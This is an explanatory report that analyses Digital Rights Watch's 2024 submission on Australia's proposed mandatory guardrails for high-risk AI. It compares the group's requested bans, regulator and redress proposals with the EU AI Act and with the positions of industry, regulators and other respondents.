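# Digital Rights Watch's 2024 submission on mandatory AI guardrails in Australia

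## What did the Australian government propose in 2024, and who is Digital Rights Watch?

On 7 October 2024 the charity Digital Rights Watch sent Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources a short submission on binding rules for artificial intelligence (AI), in response to a proposals paper the department had released a month earlier. Digital Rights Watch generally supported a new AI Act covering the whole economy. It also asked for bans on some uses of AI, a regulator able to enforce the rules, a way for people harmed by AI to seek redress, and the privacy reforms that the government had agreed to but not yet scheduled.

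Digital Rights Watch began in 2016. According to its annual report for 2020, it grew out of a meeting of people who opposed Australia's mandatory metadata retention laws, which require telecommunications companies to store records of their customers' communications. In its November *Submission to the Treasury* (2024), on AI and consumer law, which reprints the October submission as an appendix, the group describes its mission as ensuring that people in Australia are "equipped, empowered and enabled to uphold their digital rights", by which it means human rights as people exercise them online. The contact on the October submission is the chair, Elizabeth O'Shea, a human rights lawyer who specialises in public interest litigation, according to the group's *Our people* page. The group had previously made submissions on automated decision-making in 2022, on the government's first AI discussion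 paper in 2023 and to a Senate committee on AI in May 2024.

### From a discussion paper to a proposal

That discussion paper came out on 1 June 2023. It was meant to find gaps in Australia's existing governance of AI and gather ideas for filling them, according to *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023), a summary by the law firm Sidley. Consultation ran until early August, and the Australian Government counted more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals.

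The Australian Government replied to the consultation on 17 January 2024 with *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). This document is usually cited for the statement that voluntary commitments by companies are insufficient, but it reports that as a point on which submissions "broadly agreed". The government's own judgement was that existing laws do not adequately prevent harms from AI before they occur. Respondents disagreed about the remedy. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones. Some submissions had already asked for bans on behavioural manipulation, social scoring and large-scale real-time facial recognition.

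In January, the government promised to consult on "the case for and the form of" mandatory guardrails, but did not commit to introducing them. In the meantime, it would work with industry on a voluntary safety standard and on labels for AI-generated material, and appoint a temporary expert group to advise on the guardrails.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), on 5 September 2024, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Home Affairs submission*. Ed Husic, then industry minister, announced it together with the finished Voluntary AI Safety Standard. "From today, we're starting to put those protections in place," Husic (2024) said in *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, though only the voluntary protections took effect that day. Husic gave respondents four weeks, until 4 October, and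 Digital Rights Watch's submission is dated three days after that deadline. The department received more than 300 responses, according to its *Published responses* page.

The first of the paper's four parts sets out the case for regulation. The other three contain sixteen consultation questions in total, on how to define high-risk AI, what duties to attach to it, and what kind of law should impose those duties. Most Australian law that applies to AI takes effect after harm has occurred, and much of it binds the business that uses a system but not its maker. The department wanted duties that apply before harm occurs and further up the supply chain, as they already do for medicines and medical devices.

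### What would count as high-risk

For uses that someone can foresee, the department proposed six principles. An organisation would have to consider:

- the risk of unjustified harm to a person's rights under Australian human rights law and Australia's international obligations;
- the risk to a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- the risk of adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person;
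- the risk to groups of people, or to the collective rights of cultural groups;
- the risk to the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law;
- the severity and extent of all of these.

Severity and extent determine how serious the other harms must be before the guardrails apply, and are not a separate kind of harm. The department set no threshold but named factors to weigh, such as who would bear the harm, how many people it would affect, how likely it is and how well existing measures reduce it.

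The human rights principle is harder to apply in Australia than a similar principle would be in Europe, because Australia has no federal human rights act. Its federal human rights legislation deals largely with discrimination, on grounds such as age, disability, race and sex. When the European Union (EU) defined high-risk systems in its AI Act, it could refer to a Charter of Fundamental Rights that covers privacy and personal data. The department therefore also tied its principle to treaties, including the two main United Nations covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights. The Australian Human Rights Commission, the country's statutory rights body, thought an express reference necessary for the same reason, as its *Guardrails for High-risk AI* page explains. The reference widens the definition of high risk but does not give anyone a right they can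 enforce in court, because the covenants bind the Australian state and parliament has not enacted either of them as general federal law.

The EU and Canada list high-risk uses by field, such as biometrics, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The department drew heavily on Canada's draft AI law, but it worried that a list would catch harmless uses along with dangerous ones, and it asked respondents whether they preferred a list or principles. A drawback of principles is that the organisation that wants to sell or use a system makes the first judgement about whether the rules apply to it.

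General-purpose models received separate treatment. These are models that people can use, or adapt for use, for many purposes, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Nobody can foresee all the uses of such a model, so a test that starts from the intended use does not work well. Here the paper is not quite consistent. It describes this category as covering only "advanced, highly-capable" models, and some pages later proposes to apply the guardrails to every general-purpose model. Question 6 asks whether that is right, and question 7 asks how to pick out the high-risk ones, for instance by a computing threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 "FLOPS". (The glossary defines FLOPS as operations per second, which measures speed. The EU's threshold of 10^25 counts the total operations that went into training a model.)

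The department proposed to handle defence and national security uses of AI separately from civilian uses, as other jurisdictions do. It did not say what rules would govern defence and national security uses, which is relevant to Digital Rights Watch's submission because it asks for a ban on the weaponisation of AI.

Question 4 asks whether there are high-risk uses that the government "should consider banning", for example because the level of risk is unacceptable, and how the law should define them. As precedents, the department cited the EU's prohibitions on exploitative AI, on subliminal or deceptive techniques that impair a person's ability to decide, and on biometric systems that infer sensitive information, but it proposed no prohibited uses of its own. The interim response had referred throughout to "legitimate" high-risk settings. The guardrails rest on the same assumption, since they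 regulate how organisations carry out uses that the law allows.

### The ten guardrails

The duties fall on two kinds of organisation. A developer designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. A deployer supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service. One organisation can be both, and the department divided the work according to who has the information and control to deal with a given risk. For high-risk AI they would have to:

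1. Publish an accountability process, with named roles, staff training and a plan for complying with the law.
2. Run a risk management process that covers effects on people, groups and society as well as technical faults.
3. Secure the system, obtain data lawfully, disclose its sources, and check its quality and bias.
4. Test the model before release and monitor it afterwards. Developers of general-purpose models would also have to probe for dangerous capabilities.
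5. Keep meaningful human oversight, by a person qualified to interpret the output and able to step in or reverse a decision.
6. Tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them and when they are dealing with an AI system, and make best efforts to ensure that AI-generated content is detectable.
7. Give people a way to challenge a decision or complain about their treatment.
8. Share information along the supply chain, with developers explaining limits and risks and deployers reporting failures back.
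9. Keep records that authorities can inspect. Developers would also have to disclose the training of the largest, potentially dangerous models to the government.
10. Carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the other guardrails, before release and periodically after it.

Two of these are weaker than they may look. The complaints process in guardrail 7 is internal, so people who object to a decision complain to the organisation that made it. Under guardrail 10, the developer might carry out the assessment itself, because the department left open whether developers, third parties or government bodies would do it. The guardrails come closest to a prohibition in a remark under guardrail 2 that an organisation might find risks so severe that it should reconsider deploying the system at all, but the organisation would make that decision too.

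The department did not set penalties. It wrote that enforcement and liability would depend on which legal mechanism the government chose, so the last part of the paper matters more than its technical subject suggests.

### Three ways to make them law

Option 1, the domain-specific approach, would add the guardrails to existing laws one field at a time. The department reasoned that businesses and regulators already know these laws, and that a firm working in a single sector would face less duplication. Government could also learn as it went, and each regime could deal with harms in their own context. The drawbacks it listed are more serious. Agencies might define AI differently, and some regulators might not act at all because they lack money, technical skill or interest. Duties before release would be possible only where a regime already allows them. The process could be slow, and the department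 expected regulation to develop separately in each field, leaving some harms uncovered. It also conceded that comprehensive rules might require parts of the other two options.

Under Option 2, the framework approach, parliament would pass one law defining high-risk AI and the guardrails, then amend other laws to refer to it. Nobody could enforce the framework until those amendments passed. Existing regulators would then apply it with their existing powers and penalties. A single set of definitions would be easier to maintain and to align with other countries' rules. The department listed closing loopholes between regimes as a benefit, but it also listed remaining gaps as a limitation. The limitation seems better supported, because a shared definition does not extend a law to developers it was never written to cover. Many agencies would also have to change their laws at about the same time.

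Option 3, the whole-of-economy approach, is a new AI Act with its own enforceable duties. An independent regulator would oversee it, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. Where a sector's own law already met or exceeded the standard, that law could take precedence, as in the Canadian draft. The benefits listed in the paper are consistent definitions and enforcement, coverage of developers, closer alignment with the EU and Canada, and a body that builds expertise other regulators can use. However, the Act could add complexity and duplicate existing duties, regulators would have to coordinate, and setting up or empowering the right one would take time and money.

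The department recommended none of the three options, but its analysis appears to lean towards the AI Act. It described duplication and poor coordination under the Act as problems that good drafting could reduce, whereas the main weakness of the other two options, their dependence on the scope of existing law, is inherent.

### An example: screening job applications

The paper's clearest example of a high-risk use is an automated service that scans CVs and determines whether a person is suitable for a job. Such a service can deprive people of work and discriminate against whole groups. The department cited Amazon, which abandoned a hiring program that favoured men. By contrast, the rules probably wouldn't cover software that fills in payroll forms from attendance data.

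Suppose a software company (the developer) sells a CV scanner to a retail chain (the deployer). Before the sale, the company would have to assess the risks, examine its training data for bias, test how the tool performs, and design it so that a recruiter can understand and override a ranking. It would document all this, explain the tool's limits to the retailer and complete the conformity assessment. The retailer would put someone in charge of the tool, train its recruiters to interpret the scores and watch for new problems. It would tell applicants that AI was helping to decide their applications, handle their complaints, keep records and report failures to the developer. If the retailer retrained the scanner on its own past hiring decisions, it might have to commission a new assessment. It might also become a developer. The department asked for views on how far a deployer may adapt a model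 before that happens.

The paper does not name the body that would enforce this arrangement, but the descriptions of the options allow a reasonable guess. Under Option 1, the enforcer would depend on which laws parliament or the regulators had updated. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), could act on the handling of applicants' personal information. In its *DISR proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, the OAIC stressed its existing role in regulating AI. The Australian Human Rights Commission, which handles complaints under federal discrimination law, would deal with discrimination. Either body might be able to act against the retailer but not the software company.

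Option 2 would leave the same bodies in charge, but they would now use the same definition of a high-risk system. If parliament amended the Privacy Act to refer to the framework but did not amend discrimination law, the guardrails could still be missing from the law needed by an applicant whom the scanner had marked down for her sex. Under Option 3, the AI regulator could pursue both companies for breaching the guardrails, for instance the developer for inadequate testing and the retailer for failing to tell applicants about the tool. The applicant would still have to bring her own discrimination claim under existing law.

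## What did Digital Rights Watch ask for, and how strong are its arguments?

Digital Rights Watch cited only one of the department's sixteen questions, question 4 on bans, and spent most of its few pages arguing that the guardrails were not enough by themselves. It found their value hard to assess without a strategy for reducing harm and "a clear approach to enforcement". It still welcomed the guardrails as part of a shift towards taking risk seriously, after a period when it thought the government had put AI's benefits first.

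### A definition that includes simple software

The group accepted the department's use of definitions from the International Organization for Standardization, but wanted the law to cover simpler automated decision-making too, because it "can produce similar outcomes". The best-known Australian case is Robodebt, a federal scheme that used no machine learning. It calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income over fortnights, and demanded money that many of them did not owe. Digital Rights Watch's *Submission to the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), sent to the Senate in May, had named Robodebt as the kind of program that AI regulation should prevent.

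The EU defines AI more narrowly. Under its AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form, an AI system must infer from its input how to generate an output. A fixed formula like Robodebt's would probably not qualify. The group's request for a wider definition therefore makes sense for duties such as record keeping and handling complaints. It makes less sense for the bans the group also wanted, because it would widen every ban. A ban on AI that infers political opinions might then cover a spreadsheet that guesses how people vote from their suburb.

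### Systems that comply and still do harm

Digital Rights Watch's central argument is that an organisation can satisfy every guardrail "as a matter of process" and still use a tool that should not exist. It therefore asked for an early assessment of whether certain tools "should be developed and deployed at all".

The submission gave no worked example, but its proposed ban on real-time facial recognition suggests one. Suppose a police force puts cameras in a public square and compares every passing face with a watchlist in real time. The force could name a responsible officer, assess the risks, obtain the watchlist photographs lawfully and test the software on faces of different ages and skin colours. It could also put up signs, have an officer check each match before anyone acts on it, take complaints, keep logs and pass a conformity assessment. The system would still search the face of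 everyone who crossed the square, nearly all of them suspected of nothing, and nobody could attend a protest there anonymously.

These harms do not come from error, and greater accuracy makes them worse. In May, Digital Rights Watch had said that facial recognition is especially harmful where people think it is highly effective, and that nobody can change their face as they would a stolen password. It also cited a British campaign group's figure that only 15% of matches from police use of live facial recognition were correct, which the police dispute. That figure supports testing more than it supports a ban, because guardrail 4 might be able to fix the problem if it were only inaccuracy.

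The department could reply that an honest risk assessment under guardrail 2 might lead to the cameras being removed. But the police would be judging their own project, so this reply does not defeat the group's argument. The group's remedy is incomplete, though, because it did not say who would carry out the early test or by what standard. If developers did it, they would also be judging their own projects. The May submission had opposed letting industry decide how risky its own products are, so a regulator seems the more likely choice.

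Digital Rights Watch went too far when it wrote that a human rights approach leads to "an inevitable conclusion" that the law must ban some AI. Most human rights, including privacy, allow limits that are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. A rights-based approach rules out disproportionate uses, but parliament could do that by banning a whole category or by requiring a judge to approve each use. To prefer the ban, one also has to believe that case-by-case approval will fail in practice. The group gave some evidence for this in May but left it out of the October submission. It described how New York police officers got no useful match from an image of a suspect, so they submitted a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, whom they thought the suspect looked like, and arrested a man the software matched to it.

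The group also wanted the government to settle penalties immediately. It wrote that without enforcement, the guardrails would be statements that executives "are encouraged to think about, but not much else". The line first appeared in Digital Rights Watch's *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2023) as a description of Australia's voluntary AI ethics principles, which it fits better because the guardrails were to be binding. Still, respondents had to judge the guardrails without knowing whether a company that ignored them would face a large fine or a warning letter. The complaint is fair on that point, though the group suggested no penalties of its own.

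### Do the five bans follow the EU?

Digital Rights Watch asked the government to ban five kinds of AI, "following the lead of the EU". Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain practices. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which are lawful if the organisations involved meet duties much like the guardrails.

| Ban requested | Position under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Uses that pose a high risk to human rights, such as in healthcare, education and policing | Mostly lawful, with duties under Annex III. Article 5 bans a few. |
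| Manipulative "dark patterns" and the exploitation of vulnerable people | Article 5 bans both, above a threshold of harm. |
| Inferring sensitive characteristics | Article 5 bans this only for biometric data, with exceptions. |
| Real-time facial recognition in public places | Article 5 bans this only for law enforcement, with exceptions. Annex III covers other remote identification. |
| The weaponisation of AI | Article 2 puts military uses outside the Act. |

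The closest match is on manipulation, but even the description that Digital Rights Watch put in quotation marks there omits the Act's threshold. Under the text in Osborne Clarke, the technique must materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A subscription page designed to discourage people from cancelling would probably not meet that threshold.

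On sensitive characteristics, the EU bans systems that use biometric data, such as a face, to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Unlike the EU ban, Digital Rights Watch's wording is not limited to biometric data, so it would also cover Facebook's ability to predict users' sexuality and politics from their behaviour online, which the group had raised in 2023 and again in May.

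The police in the square would be breaking EU law by default, but a member state may pass a law that allows live scanning for three purposes: to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in sixteen listed categories of serious crime. Police then need approval from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start scanning first and apply within 24 hours. A shopping centre that scanned its customers would not fall under this ban, but its system would count as high-risk and data protection law might forbid the scanning.

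Digital Rights Watch asked for a ban without exceptions, on private operators as well as police. In 2023, it had separated one-to-many systems, which look for a face in a database, from one-to-one systems, which check that people are who they claim to be. It had wanted to ban one-to-many systems used for real-time or mass surveillance and strictly limit the others. The October submission is less carefully worded. It drops the distinction and, read literally, might forbid an airport gate that compares travellers with their own passports.

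The EU offers no precedent on weaponisation, since its AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Digital Rights Watch had already criticised the national security exclusion in May and urged Australia not to copy it. Its submission does not define weaponisation, which could mean weapons that choose their own targets, software that ranks targets for a commander, or automated cyberattacks.

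So the EU is a precedent for having a prohibited category, but not for most of what the group wanted to put in it. The EU's law is also not a pure example of a rights-based approach. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, described the Act as "a product safety legislation at heart" and noted that many of its prohibitions have exceptions. The group had acknowledged the exceptions in 2023. It also left out some EU bans that it could easily have borrowed, including those on social scoring and on building face databases from photographs scraped off the internet. The second omission is surprising because in May the group had wanted to prohibit the product of Clearview AI, which built its database that way.

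### Would the bans swallow the guardrails?

The request to ban uses that pose a high risk to human rights is the hardest to interpret. Risk to human rights was the first of the department's principles for deciding which systems the guardrails should cover. If the law banned every system that met this principle, the guardrails would apply mainly to systems that posed other kinds of risk. In the EU, Annex III covers software that marks students' work, prioritises emergency patients or assesses the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. Read literally, the request could ban all of these, as well as tools for the early detection of disease, which the group had praised in 2023 and May 2024 as a potential public good.

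A narrower reading is more plausible. In May, Digital Rights Watch had recommended treating the EU's high-risk list as applications to be "banned or highly restricted in their use". The October submission may have shortened this and dropped "or highly restricted". In November, when Digital Rights Watch summarised the October submission for the Treasury, it referred to systems that pose "an unacceptably high risk". On that reading, the group wanted to ban only the worst uses in each field, much as the EU bans schools from using AI to infer students' emotions (except for medical or safety reasons) and bans using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile. Parliament would then need a test to separate unacceptable risk from high risk. The submission does not offer one, and a department official reading it in October would not have had the November summary.

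### What the EU changed in 2026

None of the bans in the EU's AI Act applied when Digital Rights Watch wrote its submission, but most took effect in February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026. Nine days before they were due, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). The December 2027 date applies to the uses listed in Annex III, as members of the European Parliament had proposed, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Many of the uses in education, health and policing that Digital Rights Watch wanted banned will therefore not face the Act's high-risk duties for another year.

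The same amendment added two bans, on AI that makes sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent ("nudification") and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. They began to apply on 2 December 2026. A developer breaks them if it intends its system to produce such material, or if the system can foreseeably do so and lacks adequate safeguards. A general image generator with adequate safeguards stays lawful, so for these systems the bans work rather like a guardrail with a very large penalty. The group's October list includes neither subject, although in May the group had called deepfake pornography an increasing problem in Australia.

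The first days of the new bans support the group's insistence on enforcement. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect. One day is too short to call the ban a failure. The European digital rights network EDRi criticised the amendment for other reasons, concluding in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the changes weakened the Act overall and that legislators had rushed the new bans through the wrong procedure.

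### Privacy reform as AI regulation

In September 2024 the government introduced a bill containing what it called a first tranche of privacy reforms. Its main measures were a right to sue over invasions of privacy and the groundwork for a children's online privacy code. Digital Rights Watch welcomed the bill but objected that there was no timetable for dozens of further reforms the government had agreed to. These included a new definition of personal information, which determines what the Privacy Act covers, changes to the rules on consent, the removal of some exemptions, and a requirement that organisations handle data in a "fair and reasonable" way. By November Digital Rights Watch had gone further, calling for all 116 recommendations of the 2022 review to become law, with the outstanding ones passed within six months of the next election, whoever won.

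Digital Rights Watch argued that companies were training AI on personal information under an outdated idea of consent, and that this made discriminatory and otherwise harmful results more likely. Privacy law also affects the guardrails more directly, in a way the group did not spell out. Guardrail 3 requires organisations to obtain data lawfully, so its strength depends on what privacy law forbids. If the Privacy Act accepts a consent clause that nobody reads, a developer who relies on that clause has complied with that part of the guardrail.

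Privacy reform would not address every harm, as the group conceded in May. The CV scanner in the department's example could score women lower using only information they had willingly supplied.

### Option 3, and why Option 1 looked like inaction

Digital Rights Watch thought Option 1, the domain-specific approach, was "at risk of being functionally equivalent to inaction". The group listed privacy, administrative, online safety, corporations, intellectual property, consumer and discrimination law among the fields involved, and expected political disputes and delay. This is a prediction, but privacy reform supports it. Two years after the privacy review, the government had introduced only a first tranche of changes to a single Act, and Option 1 would mean repeating that process in each of the other fields.

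Delay is a weaker argument for Option 3, the whole-of-economy approach. The EU took more than three years to turn a draft of its AI Act into a signed law, and has now postponed a central part of it. A government that amended existing laws one at a time might have some protections in force earlier. The group's argument about enforcement is a better case for a new Act. In May, Digital Rights Watch had accepted that existing laws cover many of the harms, but thought it unrealistic to rely on individuals to bring claims when they may not know that an AI system has harmed them, or which company is responsible. A regulator with its own powers of investigation does not have to wait for a victim to work that out.

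In October the group wanted such a regulator to have the power to demand transparency from industry, intervene in how developers implement the rules, and issue guidance. The regulator might also act as a clearing house for complaints and recommend policy changes. This would give people somewhere to complain besides the internal process in guardrail 7, although the group did not say whether the regulator would decide complaints or only pass them on. In May the group had proposed tougher powers, including fines, orders to retrain a model, and the power to stop the use of unsafe systems. The October submission also does not address the OAIC's concern that a new AI regulator would duplicate the work of existing regulators and cause confusion.

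The group thought other laws would still need improving if a new Act were passed. Its November submission proposed changing consumer law to cover low- and medium-risk AI products, to which the guardrails would not apply.

### A civil claim for people harmed by AI

Digital Rights Watch wanted "a meaningful path to redress" for people harmed by AI. It asked the government to consider what it called an EU proposal to introduce a tort, a civil wrong for which someone can sue without having a contract. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. The group's description is inaccurate because the directive would not have created a new wrong. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains that the directive would have left the grounds of liability to member states and made existing claims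 easier to prove.

It would have done this in two ways. First, a court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system once the claimant had shown that the claim was plausible. Second, the directive included a "presumption of causality". Suppose a CV scanner rejects an applicant, and its developer had failed to test it for bias as the law required. To win damages, she would normally have to prove that this failure led to the rejection, which is very hard to do from outside the system. Under the directive, the court would presume that link unless the developer rebutted it. She would still have to prove the developer's fault and her own loss. If a recruiter had made the final decision with the score as advice, a passage in the preamble suggested that the directive might not apply at all, although according to Verfassungsblog, courts could have found a way round it.

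The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and published the formal notice on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Australia therefore lost the model that the group had pointed to, but a withdrawal for lack of political support is weak evidence about whether the presumption would have worked. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. It does not compensate for purely financial loss or violations of personality rights, so it would miss much of the discrimination and privacy harm that concerned Digital Rights Watch.

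Digital Rights Watch made better versions of this request in other submissions. In November, it asked the Treasury for a presumption of causality in consumer claims over defective or unsafe AI products, which is much closer to what the EU had proposed. In May, it had suggested a new claim for unfair treatment by an AI system, perhaps with standard compensation amounts where harm is hard to quantify. That would be a new tort, and it would suit people who had suffered indignity from a system but could not show a financial loss.

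### What the submission leaves out

The October submission does not mention Option 2, the framework approach. This weakens its case for an AI Act (Option 3), since arguing against Option 1 does not show that Option 3 is better than Option 2. The group could have extended its argument to Option 2, which also depends on amending many laws before anyone can enforce it. The group also found the ten guardrails insufficient but did not discuss any of them individually, so the department did not learn which ones it would strengthen.

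Digital Rights Watch also does not discuss general-purpose models in the submission, although the department asked two questions about them. In May, it had criticised the EU for not classing generative models as high-risk despite the harm they can do. It had also dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as a distraction that serves the industry's interests. Both views were relevant to the department's question about which models the guardrails should cover.

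The most important omission is a federal human rights act. Digital Rights Watch had made this its leading recommendation in 2023, together with a charter of digital rights, and repeated it in May 2024. In October it told the department that a human rights approach "requires enforceability", but did not ask for the act that would let people enforce their rights. An AI regulator could enforce the bans and guardrails, but could not help a person whose rights an AI system had violated in a way that parliament had not thought to prohibit.

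## How did industry and others answer the same questions?

Digital Rights Watch was one of more than 300 respondents. The department had published 275 of the responses by 17 October 2024, according to *Taking responsibility*, a note from the law firm MinterEllison (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). Husic described overwhelming support for regulating high-risk AI but disagreement over how to do it, the *Sydney Morning Herald* reported in *Time-Consuming and Costly* (Swan, 2024). Human rights organisations, media companies and many academic institutions wanted an AI Act, while the software company Atlassian and the four biggest banks did not. Swan gave no count for each option, and a count would not measure public opinion anyway, since respondents chose to take part.

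### How far industry accepted binding rules

The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA) represents technology companies of all sizes and took part in the government's temporary expert group. On the day the paper came out, AIIA (2024) urged the government to adopt the guardrails "swiftly", before the next election. Four weeks later, AIIA's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) warned against "a rush into legislation". It rejected Option 3 as heavy-handed and supported a narrow version of Option 2, based on principles and outcomes "rather than explicit legislation", with the detail left to technical standards. Option 2 is itself legislation, so it is unclear how much of this version would be binding.

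Ai Group, an employers' organisation, called a risk management process "critical" and supported most of the other guardrails, provided that small firms got simpler procedures. Its *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024) recommended a blend of Options 1 and 2. Ai Group wanted workplace relations treated separately, as it thought employers already faced too many overlapping laws in that area. This exception could be large, since the department's clearest example of high-risk AI was a hiring tool.

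The Tech Council of Australia, whose members include Atlassian, Canva and Telstra, supported the paper in its *TCA Summary*, a September briefing for members, and favoured options that used established regulators. In its submission, the council opposed both an AI Act and a single AI regulator, Swan reported. It had opposed "wide-scale blanket bans or moratoria" in an earlier submission, according to InnovationAus' *Tech Council balks at EU-style AI Act*.

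Financial and business bodies also offered qualified support. AusPayNet, the payments industry body, generally supported the proposals in *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), and the company directors' institute, AICD (2024), agreed that AI's unique risks need careful management. AFIA, which represents finance companies, asked in *AI Mandatory Guardrails* (2024) for a clear definition of "high risk" and consistency with the companies' existing duties. AFMA, the financial markets association, worried in *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) that the guardrails could place disproportionate burdens on firms innovating in good faith.

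The media companies in Swan's account are the only part of industry reported to have backed Option 3. The journalists' and artists' union, the MEAA, also wanted an AI Act and complained that generative AI was already being used to steal its members' work. Media companies may have had a similar motive.

The firmest opposition came from think tanks. The Menzies Research Centre's *MRC Submission* (2024) compared the government's approach to banning the development of fast cars because drivers might speed. The comparison does not suit the guardrails, which ban nothing and are more like a requirement to fit brakes. It suits Digital Rights Watch's proposed bans a little better, though several of those target particular uses, as a speed limit does.

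### What should count as high-risk?

AIIA pointed out that the department's paper did not say whether a system had to meet one of the six principles or several to count as high-risk. If one was enough, AIIA feared that the broad principles on human rights and on the economy and society would catch low-risk uses. It wanted the law to treat a system as high-risk only where there was a "clear and imminent threat of harm", with most weight on health and safety.

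That test would probably exclude the department's CV scanner, because it puts nobody in imminent danger. AIIA also asked for a short list of uses with clear risks to human rights, privacy or safety, which might include the scanner, but it did not reconcile the two requests.

The Australian Human Rights Commission also wanted principles, but with a non-exhaustive list that expressly included hiring, promotion and dismissal. In *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), it reasoned that people who cannot see how a system reached its decision may be unable to prove discrimination. Ai Group accepted principles with examples but disliked a simple division between high risk and everything else. It suggested several levels, modelled on Australia's fire danger ratings. The think tank Per Capita disagreed with Ai Group about the need for an AI Act, but it also wanted several levels.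 In its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), it recommended separate lists of high-, medium- and low-risk activities. Digital Rights Watch did not say whether it preferred principles or a list.

General-purpose models divided respondents more sharply. AIIA opposed treating them all as high-risk, because many do harmless work such as answering customers' questions. It also criticised the EU's computing threshold for treating a model's size as a measure of its danger. It preferred to regulate by use, which does not address uses that nobody foresees. Ai Group found the models' inclusion "understandable" and asked for clearer indicators of risk. In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the consumer group CHOICE wanted all general-purpose systems classed as high-risk and some of their uses possibly banned.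 Digital Rights Watch took no position on these models in October.

### Developers and deployers

AIIA thought the department's definitions of developer and deployer overlapped. An ordinary end-user might count as a deployer, and a business whose data continually retrained a model might become a developer without intending to. AIIA asked the department to test the definitions on real supply chains first, and thought contracts would divide responsibility better in the short term. Contracts can settle which company pays, but a job applicant rejected by a retailer's hiring software generally could not enforce the retailer's contract with the software company, because the applicant is not a party to it.

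AIIA also objected to disclosing training data, because this could expose trade secrets and would not show a deployer how well a model suits its purpose. The second reason is good, since a retailer would learn more about a CV scanner by testing it on past applications than by reading a description of its datasets. However, a test would not show whether the developer had obtained the data lawfully, as guardrail 3 also requires.

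Ai Group was concerned that continued monitoring would tie a supplier to its customer for longer than a sale normally does, and so discourage small firms from building AI. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney was more concerned with people affected by decisions. Its *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024) proposed a presumption that whoever is responsible for a decision made using AI is legally liable for its effects. In the hiring example, the responsible party would usually be the retailer. Digital Rights Watch did not discuss how to divide the duties.

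### Public bodies on both sides

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic advisory body, ruled out Option 3, saw advantages in Option 1 and was willing to consider Option 2. Its *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) says the government should first ask whether existing laws deal with a risk adequately. If they do not, the government should try to clarify or amend them, and only then consider new regulation, which it should introduce only if the benefits exceed the costs.

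The privacy regulator, the OAIC, preferred Option 2 because it expected Option 1 to leave gaps. In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the corporate regulator, ASIC, favoured Options 1 and 2 because they made clear which regulator was responsible for what, but conceded that Option 3 might regulate the AI supply chain more efficiently. This concession is significant because existing laws are weakest where they do not reach the developer. The Reserve Bank of Australia had no preference, according to its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024).

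The Human Rights Commission, CHOICE and Per Capita supported an AI Act. So did ACCAN, the communications consumer body, in its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024). The Australian Academy of Science supported one too in its *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024), and also wanted more public investment in AI. The Human Technology Institute thought either Option 2 or Option 3 would work with careful drafting.

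| Respondent | Option | Bans | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Rights Watch | 3 | Five categories | A new AI regulator |
| AIIA | Narrow 2 | A "blacklist" of four uses, but unclear whether banned or only high-risk | An "effective regulatory body or mechanism" |
| Ai Group | Blend of 1 and 2 | No view given | No view given on a new one |
| Tech Council of Australia | Against 3 | Against blanket bans in an earlier submission | Existing regulators |
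| Productivity Commission | 1, possibly 2 | Generally against bans on general-purpose technologies | Existing regulators, with enough resources |
| OAIC | 2 | No view given | Existing regulators, with better coordination |
| Australian Human Rights Commission | 3 | Social scoring, sexual deepfakes and, until a specific law exists, some facial recognition | An AI Commissioner |
| CHOICE | 3 | Facial recognition, social scoring and intentional manipulation | An AI Commissioner and a digital ombudsman |
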